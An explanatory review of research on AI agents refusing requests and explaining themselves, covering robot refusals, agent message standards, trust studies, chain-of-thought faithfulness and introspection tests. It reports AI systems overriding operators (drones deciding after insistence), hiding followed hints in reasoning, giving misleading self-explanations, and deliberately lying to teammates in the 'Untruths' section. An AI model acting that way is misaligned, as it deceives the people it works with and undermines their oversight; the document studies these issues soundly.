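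In the demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands at the edge of a surface and a person tells it to walk forward. The robot has no reason to refuse, so it adopts the goal. Its sonar then detects no floor ahead, the goal fails, and the system records why. The robot says, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When the person repeats the command, the robot already believes there is no support, so it rejects the request under its safety rule before trying anything and says, "But, it is unsafe." The person promises to catch it. The robot treats the promise as an exception to the rule and walks forward at the next command.

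The person could resolve this refusal because the robot had named the missing floor as the reason. If it had said only "I cannot do that," the person could not have ruled out other causes, such as a broken leg. The demonstration shows the mechanism can work, but Briggs and Scheutz had not yet tested it systematically. They also hand-coded the part that turns facts into reasons, so the robot can explain only the kinds of failure they had prepared for.

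A fuller system would also need to reason about how conditions might change. If the robot doesn't know how to do something, Briggs and Scheutz think it should consider whether it could learn, from whom, and if it could learn before the requester needs the result. Saying "I don't know how, but I could learn it from agent C in five minutes" may be more useful than a plain refusal.

### Requests that are possible but not worth it

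Dannenhauer and colleagues object that the five conditions leave out measures of cost and risk. A planning agent may have a workable plan that is much more expensive or dangerous than the requester assumed, but it cannot refuse on those grounds under the five conditions.

Suppose the requester thinks moving the obstacle will take two minutes, but the surveillance agent estimates 40. If the agent is free and has a duty to help, the request still passes all five checks, so the conditions can be too permissive about time. The safety rule can be too strict, because any possible harm to an agent makes the goal unsafe, whether it is a slight chance of a scratch or a serious chance of injury.

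A designer could repair this by limiting the time or other resources a task may use, or by counting them as part of the goal's priority. The explanation would then need numbers. Saying "It will take 40 minutes, not two. Do you still want me to do it?" lets the requester correct the agent if the task is more urgent than the agent realised, whereas applying a fixed limit and answering "That would take too long" would not.

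In *The Ideal Rebellion*, Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues point out that many goals have both good and bad effects, so an agent that refused everything with a bad effect would achieve very little. They leave to future work how best to explain a refusal based on such a trade-off. The agent would have to mention both the harm it is avoiding and the benefit it is giving up, or the requester may think it has overlooked the benefit.

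An agent may not know in advance what it will need to refuse. *Rebel agents that adapt to goal expectation failures* (2020) presents an agent that learns why its expectations failed, so that it can refuse justifiably in circumstances its designers did not foresee.

### Why it is hard to prove that no acceptable plan exists

An agent sometimes refuses because it can't find any acceptable way to achieve the goal. Such a refusal is much harder to justify than a plan, because the agent has to rule out every possible plan instead of producing one that works. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a trillion different sequences of 12 steps. Planners can discard most sequences without checking them individually, but Dannenhauer and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible in general.

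They suggest that the agent support its refusal by exploring alternatives. It can question its own plan and try others, or check alternatives that its teammate proposes. The surveillance agent could try moving the obstacle before mapping, after mapping, or during a break, and find that each option makes the map late. It could then say, "I found no way to help you and still finish the map by 10:40." If the requester suggests leaving out the north side of the map, the agent can check that too. This resembles the planning method described earlier, in which a user's suggestion becomes a constraint on a new plan.

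The agent should say that it *found* no acceptable plan, because the failed alternatives do not prove that the goal is impossible. Listing them still shows the requester what stands in the way. In this example it is the deadline, which the requester can ask the supervisor to extend. If the agent had tried only three poor alternatives, its list would sound just as confident, but its grounds for refusing would be much weaker.

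Refusing a particular action on principle is easier to justify. Boggs and colleagues describe a proposal by Bringsjord and others to write ethical rules in formal logic, so that an agent can prove that a command violates them and show its operator the proof. The proof concerns one command, so the agent does not have to search through all possible plans. Its conclusion can still be wrong if the rules or facts it starts from are wrong.

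### What message standards require

Software agents often refuse each other in standard formats, which affect how much of a reason they can give. In an older message language for agents, *Basic responses* defines a "sorry" message for an agent that understands a query but can't provide an answer. A comment describing the circumstances is optional.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, defines "refuse" as declining an action and explaining why (FIPA, 2002). The message must contain the action and a proposition that gives the reason. In FIPA's example, an agent refuses to reserve a plane ticket because the requester's account doesn't have enough money. But the proposition may simply be "true", so an agent can meet the standard without giving an informative reason.

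FIPA also notes that the recipient may not understand the reason, though a cooperative agent will try to explain its refusal constructively. If the surveillance agent gives the reason "insufficient-funds" and the requester has no rule for that term, the requester learns no more than it would from "true".

FIPA's formal model requires an agent that refuses a request to believe that the action is not feasible. This fits refusals caused by an empty account or a missing privilege. It fits the surveillance agent's refusal less well, because that agent can move the obstacle but has given priority to something else. To use the message correctly, it would have to count its other commitment as a precondition that it can't meet. The recipient could then mistake a choice for an inability, unless the reason makes clear which it is.

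The newer Agent2Agent protocol instead has a "rejected" state, which Google Cloud's *REST Resource* describes as applying to a task that an agent has decided not to perform, either at the start or once it finds that it "can't or won't proceed". The state doesn't distinguish inability from unwillingness, so an agent that wants to give its reason has to put it in a message.

If the agent only needs more input or authentication, it can mark the task as interrupted instead of rejecting it. Rejection ends the task. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, an agent that tries to subscribe to updates on a rejected task gets an error. So the requester in the obstacle example can't wait for the rejected task to reopen at 10:40. It has to read the time in the accompanying message and submit a new task.

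| Message or state | Place for a reason | What the requester knows without one |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | Optional comment | The agent understood but has no answer |
| FIPA "refuse" | Required, but may be just "true" | The action is not done, and the agent considers it infeasible |
| Agent2Agent "rejected" | A separate message | The agent will not do the task, and the task has ended |

Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is meant for "potentially opaque" agents, which can work together without access to each other's internal state. Another version of the specification adds that agents don't have to share their internal thoughts, plans or tools. This protects companies that don't want to reveal how their agents work. Agents can still volunteer reasons for refusing a request, and these are, if anything, more important here, because a requester that can't inspect the other agent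 has few other ways to learn why it refused.

### Disobeying, lying and trust

*I know this looks bad, but I can explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how explanations affect trust when a teammate does something objectionable. In an online experiment, 156 people responded to scenarios about a teammate who was either a person or an AI. An explanation increased trust in an AI that had disobeyed a human's orders, but reduced trust in one that had lied.

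This may be because explaining disobedience can show that the agent was pursuing a goal the team shares. Explaining a lie confirms that the agent will deceive its teammates, which also gives them reason to doubt the explanation. The experiment measured trust and perceived effectiveness in hypothetical situations, not actual teamwork. Participants' gender and ethical outlook also affected how they saw the AI, so one explanation may not suit everyone.

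An agent could avoid an awkward refusal by saying yes and then quietly not doing the task, but that would be lying as well as disobeying. Briggs and colleagues warn that this gives people a false picture of the robot and can destroy their trust once they find out. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that explaining the deception afterwards would make things worse.

Trust can also depend on how a refusal turns out. In Aha and Coman's example, an engineer refuses to continue with a project unless her supervisor delays the release to fix a dangerous flaw, and her standing as an expert may rise as a result. They expect trust in an agent to rise or fall depending on why it refused and how everyone behaved afterwards, which a single rating given straight after the refusal can't capture.

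### Drones that object to their orders

Boggs and colleagues simulated an operator who directs five drones to spray herbicide on invasive plants. The spray also kills endangered plants nearby, which the drones try to protect. A drone that finds an endangered plant in range tells the operator that it objects, explains why, and suggests other targets if it can. The operator either accepts the objection or insists, in which case the drone makes the final decision.

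The drones can also give each other reasons to refuse. If one drone sees an endangered plant that another has missed, it tells the other drone, which may then object to the orders it was given.

Boggs and colleagues varied the density of plants, the ratio of endangered to invasive plants, the probability that the operator would insist, and the probability that a drone would then give way. They ran each of the 225 combinations three times. As the operator went from never insisting to always insisting, the share of invasive plants removed rose by about 60 percentage points, and the share of endangered plants that survived fell by about as much. As the drones went from never giving way to always giving way, removal rose and survival fell by only about 20 points each.

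Boggs and colleagues suggest that the drones' stubbornness matters less because it affects the outcome only when the operator insists. This can't be the whole explanation, because the operator's insistence also affects the outcome only if the drone then gives way. If each happens with probability 0.5, a drone carries out a disputed order with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and raising either probability to 1 doubles that to 0.5. The two should therefore matter equally in a single dispute. Repeated orders may explain why stubbornness matters less, but the published averages do not show this.

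Stubborn drones were an advantage when Boggs and colleagues scored saving endangered plants twice as highly as removing invasive ones. They were a disadvantage when the weights were reversed and made no difference when the weights were equal. An agent that doesn't know how its team values the two outcomes therefore can't tell how firmly it should refuse.

The simulation can't show whether explanations help. The operator receives the drone's reason but makes a weighted random choice, as does the drone when the operator insists, so an excellent reason would have the same effect as a nonsensical one. To test explanations, Boggs and colleagues would need an operator that sometimes changes its mind on learning which plants are at risk, and a comparison with drones that object without saying why.

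### How firmly to refuse

People respond to objections from a robot. Briggs and colleagues summarise a series of experiments in which participants told a small robot to knock down towers made of soda cans. The robot had just built a red tower, and it protested when told to knock that one down. It showed distress if participants persisted, and gave in after three repeated requests. Between a third and a half of the participants who returned to the red tower stopped before the robot gave in. The effect also appeared when the robot was not humanoid, when its protests were written instead of spoken, and when it had not built the tower.

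A hidden experimenter controlled the robots, so these experiments tested people's reactions, not a robot's judgement. They also didn't separate the effect of the robot's reason from that of its distress, so participants may have stopped because they accepted its objection or because they felt sorry for it.

In a later experiment, Briggs and colleagues compared different wordings. The 58 participants included in the analysis watched videos of a robot teaching two people the board game Battleship. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot responded to each request either by asking a question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or by rebuking the player and saying the request was wrong.

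| | Mild question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a hint | Appropriate | Clearly too harsh, and the robot became less likeable |
| Request to look in the wallet | Somewhat too mild | Appropriate |

The evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint was much stronger than the evidence that the question was too mild for the wallet. The mild question also did not clearly make people like the robot less. Briggs and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should err on the side of mildness when it is unsure how serious a request is, at least if the goal is for people to like it.

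Responding too mildly can be risky. Briggs and colleagues cite earlier work by Jackson and Williams, which found that a robot can have a bad influence merely by asking for clarification of an inappropriate request, perhaps because the question suggests that it might comply. The mild question in the Battleship experiment did not suggest that the robot might comply, and it did not change how serious or permissible people considered the request. A robot can therefore be polite to the person while making its refusal clear.

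A robot can word a refusal to focus on what it would be doing wrong ("I would be a bad robot if I did that") or to blame the requester ("You're a bad person for asking"). The requester may not have known that the request was improper, so Briggs and colleagues want robots to consider the requester's intentions and their own uncertainty before assigning blame. Because small differences in wording matter, they also advise against leaving refusals to language models that do not explicitly consider how people will interpret the wording.

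These findings concern people's reactions to robots that refused on moral grounds. A software agent has no feelings that polite wording could spare, and a refusal because of a busy schedule doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. For most refusals between teammates, getting the reason right probably matters more than choosing the right degree of firmness.

### Reasons to withhold a reason

A reason for refusing can reveal private information. If the surveillance agent says that it is mapping for the supervisor, the requester learns about the supervisor's plans. FIPA's airline example is harmless because the empty account belongs to the requester, but if it belonged to a third party, the same reason would reveal that party's finances. Agents from different companies may have good grounds to withhold such information.

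The agent can often give a less specific answer instead. From "I am busy until 10:40; ask agent C", the requester learns when to return and whom to ask, but not the mapping. This works less well for an impasse or a safety problem, where the requester has to know what is wrong to fix it. An agent that can't reveal even that much should at least say whether a later request could succeed.

When a robot explains why it refuses, the requester also learns what they could say to change its decision. The robot at the edge walked forward because someone promised to catch it, and it could not check the promise. Boggs and colleagues mention another demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz in which the robot refuses to walk into an obstacle until a person tells it that the obstacle is not solid. In either demonstration, a person who wanted to damage the robot could have said the same thing.

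The robot would be harder to deceive if it kept its reason for refusing to itself, but then honest teammates couldn't correct it when it is wrong. It would be safer for the robot to treat a reply to its refusal as evidence, not as an instruction. It could test the obstacle gently, or accept a promise to catch it only from someone whose role makes them responsible for its safety. Requesters should not be able to claim exceptions to some principles. For example, an agent that refuses to harm a person can explain why without inviting the requester to negotiate.

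The most serious objection is that a good-sounding reason can make a bad refusal look justified. An agent that wants to avoid moving the obstacle could always claim to be mapping, and its teammates might trust it more for having explained itself. The increase in trust that Zhang and colleagues found does not rule this out.

But a bare "no" would not protect the team either, because it gives teammates nothing to check. If the agent says it is mapping for the supervisor until 10:40, the requester can ask the supervisor, look at the map, or see what the agent does at 10:40. A record of the agent's decisions would allow a more thorough check later. A false reason is therefore riskier for the agent than no reason, if its teammates can check the claim and sometimes do.

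## Whether an agent's account of its internal state is accurate

A false reason can also leave the team worse off than if the agent had said nothing. Suppose a BW4T agent announces that it is fetching the orange block, so its partner starts looking for the next colour. The partner saves 10 seconds if the announcement is true, but loses 30 seconds if it is false, because the partner ends up holding a block that the team can't use yet. The announcement then helps on average only if it is true more than 75% of the time (the break-even point, where 0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 30). An agent can fall below that without lying if it is wrong about why it acts.

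### Faithful, plausible and useful for prediction

An explanation can make sense to the listener (be plausible) without giving the real cause of the behaviour (being faithful). For example, an observer might invent a second package to explain the delivery drone's turn. That explanation is plausible but wrong, and it would sound just as convincing if the drone gave it.

Since the true cause of an agent's behaviour is usually hidden, researchers often test an explanation by how much better an observer predicts the agent's behaviour in new cases after reading it. This measure is called *simulatability*. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that claims to refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This is a poor rule, but if the claim is true, an observer can predict exactly where the model will refuse too much or too little.

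Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 70% of an agent's choices without an explanation and 79% with one, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 0.3. A negative value means the explanation misled the observer.

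A high score does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful. Suppose the drone says that it avoids areas marked blue on the map, but it actually detects water with a sensor. The operator will predict its routes correctly until the drone meets a flood that isn't on the map. A faithful explanation can also score zero if the observer could already predict everything it implies.

### Three sources of explanation

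A belief-desire-intention program can read its explanation from a record of what it did. Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, describe such a program for a planetary rover. If someone asks why it drilled, the answer can go back step by step:

1. It drilled because it selected the plan that ends in drilling.
2. It selected that plan because it believed it was at the sampling location and had the goal of taking a sample.
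3. It believed it was at the location because an earlier plan, which drove it there, added that belief.
4. It selected the driving plan partly because its sensors reported safe terrain.

The explanation goes back only as far as the sensor input, because that input comes from outside the program. Within that limit, it is faithful if the record is complete, since it contains the rules the program actually ran.

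A faithful explanation can still be false about the world. In this small program, the driving plan adds the belief "at the location" when it orders the move, and no rule checks that the rover arrived. If the wheels slip, the rover will drill in the wrong place and faithfully explain that it believed it was in the right one. This kind of error is useful because a teammate who knows the rover's position can see which belief to correct. In the dialogue Dennis and Oren designed for this purpose, the two sides compare their versions of events until they find where they disagree.

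A learned policy gives a weaker guarantee that the agent's account is accurate. The Overcooked-AI agent announces the subtask that drives its next movement, though it can't commit to that subtask for longer. But the subtask's label could be wrong. If training had left the agent moving towards the dishes whenever it selected "fetch an onion", it would still announce "fetch an onion".

A language model writes an account of itself the same way it writes any other text, and nothing in its design forces that account to match what produced its action. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, such accounts are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and a model may give a coherent but misleading reason because of bias or a tendency to please the user. People have a similar problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Nisbett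 and Wilson in which participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

Reasoning models write out their working, or "chain of thought", before they answer. This text can influence the answer, so it is more closely connected to the decision than an explanation written afterwards, but it can still leave out the factor that most affected the answer.

| Source | What connects the explanation to the action | Where it can fail |
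|---|---|---|
| Belief-desire-intention program | The agent reports the rules and beliefs it used | The beliefs may be false, and the explanation ends at the sensors |
| Learned policy with subtasks | The subtask controls the movements | The next choice may differ, and the agent can't say why it made this one |
| Language model | Only what it learned in training, plus any reasoning it wrote first | It may invent or omit any part |

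### Planted hints

Researchers can't observe what caused a language model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor prefers C. If the model switches to C, they check whether the hint appears in its stated reasoning.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints it had followed, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. They acknowledged the hint in 70% of the 10,276 cases where they switched answers, with rates from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge the hint than smaller ones.

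The same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 75% in Young's version, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed since the first test. The higher scores therefore do not show that models have become more honest.

The choice of judge also affects which hints models seem to hide. Young's main judge was a language model that decided whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. Another method searched for telltale words, then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models.

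| Hint | Main judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose C in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes it is C" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| C appears as the answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes from the first column that models are least open about social pressure. That would be a problem in a team, where an agent might go along with a supervisor's guess and present it as its own judgement. But the professor hint has the highest rate in the second column. Models apparently almost always mention the professor but less often make clear that they followed the professor's opinion.

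A teammate who receives only a model's final answer may see even less than the judges did. By a rough word search, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, but the models were instructed to select exactly one answer, so they may just have been brief. In either case, the teammate would often not learn about the hint.

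Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They took cases that failed the hint test and replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the written reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

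They also generated many explanations for the same question. One small model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts. This supports their distinction, but it is little help to a teammate who gets one message, because a 13% chance per attempt is enough to produce that result if every attempt is equally likely to mention the hint. Extra attempts hardly helped with hints hidden in metadata or visual markers.

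### Predicting behaviour on altered inputs

Hint tests reveal less about models that ignore the hints. Mayne and colleagues expect such models to become more common as models improve, so they tested whether explanations help an observer predict a model's answers to slightly different questions. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer, also a language model, then predicts how the first model would judge a patient who differs in one or two details.

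Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Each model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by between 4 and 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

Mayne and colleagues also found that 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

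To test whether a model's explanations reflect special knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, which the researchers interpret as a sign of self-knowledge. But the other models' explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another capable model could have supplied.

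People may benefit less than software observers from an agent's explanations of itself. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. When people saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. In a related test covering three models' explanations, a weaker language model judge improved by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15.

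The human result is worrying for teams because people became much more confident but barely more accurate. One participant abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. The study was too small to rule out a somewhat larger gain in accuracy, but it found no evidence that the added confidence was justified.

The least favourable results concern behaviour that is hard to explain. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched for unexpected behaviour in responses to realistic prompts, then edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, the model Gemma misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled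 it.

Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to train two models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on prompts from a different source. Training them to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. In a separate comparison, a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did, so there was no sign of privileged self-knowledge.

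| Study | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Young | The most open model acknowledged 90% of the hints it followed | The least open acknowledged 40%, and final answers rarely mentioned hints |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explanations from all 18 models improved prediction | 5% to 15% misled every observer |
| Hong and Roth | Language model judges predicted much better | People became far more confident but hardly more accurate |
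| Karvonen and colleagues | Models learned to predict the effects of edits | Trained explanations misled strong observers |

The studies by Mayne and Karvonen used different models and examined different behaviour. Mayne's models mostly made decisions from a short list of facts about a person, so an explanation could simply name the facts that affected the decision. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was unexpected. Their results are probably more relevant to teammates, who most need an explanation when an agent's behaviour is surprising. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already found that faithfulness varied with the model and the task, so a good score on medical profiles is weak evidence that a robot will explain a detour accurately.

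Using language models as observers adds another uncertainty. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that these observers often predict a model's answer by solving the task themselves, and that explanations change their predictions only slightly. Mayne and colleagues subtract the observers' accuracy without explanations, so that ability doesn't inflate their results. But a person might still use the same explanation differently.

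### Tests of introspection

A self-report can be accurate by chance. For example, an agent that always claims to be confident will be right whenever it happens to be confident. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore sets three requirements besides accuracy. The report must change if the internal state changes, the model must not infer the state from its own earlier output, and the model must register the state internally before describing it.

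To test this, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and inserted the pattern while the model was doing something else. He then asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. In the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They detected it before writing anything from which they could have inferred it.

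In another experiment, which is closer to explaining an action, Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. The model normally called it an accident. If he first inserted the internal pattern for "bread", the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state, but Lindsey could make it claim an intention it never had.

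Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether tests like these show introspection. In one type of test, models predicted labels derived from their own internal states, but simple classifiers given only the input did equally well. In another, models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to the input, so they may only have detected an anomaly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion after changing a model's internal state while keeping the visible text the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed.

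A model that passed all these tests might still give poor explanations, because noticing the concept "bread" is much simpler than knowing which of several goals, observations and instructions led to a choice.

### Untruths that help the team

An agent can also deliberately give a false explanation because it is shorter or leads a teammate to act in a useful way. The planning method described earlier rules this out by requiring every correction to agree with the robot's own model. Without that rule, the same algorithm can search for such false explanations.

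Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 people online what they thought of teammates giving false explanations. In one scenario, a rescuer takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks several passages, and a teammate with an old map asks why. The rescuer could list all the blockages, or could explain the route in fewer words by falsely saying that a single door is blocked. Some participants imagined two human teammates, some judged a robot that misled a human, and some imagined misleading a robot themselves.

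Participants were fairly accepting of this lie, especially when it was told to a robot, which about 60% approved of. Approval largely disappeared if the teammate would later find out, unless the teammate was a robot. Participants were more divided on a second lie, in which a rescuer steers a teammate elsewhere by claiming to have already searched an area. Across all scenarios, people tended to be clearly for or against misleading a teammate, with no consensus.

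They were most comfortable with a third option, a true statement that the left and right parts of the building were not connected in the upper half of the map. The rescuer had not used this fact to plan the route, so the explanation was accurate about the building but not faithful to the decision. Only 15% objected when both teammates were human. The explanation may be enough if the teammate only needs to accept this route, but it is less useful for predicting the next one, because the rescuer planned around individual blockages.

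These were opinions about imagined situations in which the lie was supposed to help. In practice, the agent would have to be right about all the lie's consequences. A teammate who believes the door is blocked won't try it as an escape route. If the rescuer who falsely reported searching an area is then delayed, nobody will look for victims there. The explanation also can't be checked and corrected in the usual way, because the agent already knows it is false.

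Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the problem to a doctor who withholds information for a patient's own good. They ask what the patient is consenting to if the doctor hides part of the truth, and cite a court ruling against a surgeon who failed to mention a 1% to 2% risk of paralysis. Similarly, a teammate who agrees to a plan after being given a false reason hasn't agreed to the real plan. Discovering the lie also does lasting harm, since explaining a lie afterwards reduced trust in an AI teammate in the study described earlier.

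### What a teammate can check

The easiest check is to compare what an agent announces with what it does. If it says it is going to B3 and turns into A1, its partner has less reason to rely on the next announcement. Even if it does go to B3, the partner still doesn't know whether the reason it gave for going there was the real one.

A stronger check is to change the condition that the agent cites as its reason. If an agent says it avoids B3 because the doorway is blocked, its partner can clear the doorway and see whether the agent goes in. Language models can respond differently to identical inputs, so one attempt proves little. Karvonen and colleagues took 30 responses to each version of a prompt in their main evaluation. A team would normally have to run these repeated tests in a simulator before the work begins.

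| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare announcements with actions | Broken or outdated promises | A false reason for an action the agent did take |
| Change the stated reason | A reason that made no difference | Other causes that the agent left out |
| Ask another teammate | False claims about orders or surroundings | False claims about the agent's preferences |
| Read the agent's log or written reasoning | Beliefs and influences missing from the message | Anything the agent did not record |

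Looking inside a language model is not yet a dependable alternative to relying on its own account. Karvonen and colleagues gave observers three tools for interpreting a model's internal activity, and none improved their predictions. The tools usually detected both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that caused it, but almost never the connection between the two.

Occasional errors are also easy to miss. If 5% of an agent's announcements are false, a teammate who checks 20 of them has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). An agent that misleads its team only when it has something to gain could pass many more checks. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether a model's explanations stay faithful when it has a reason to mislead.
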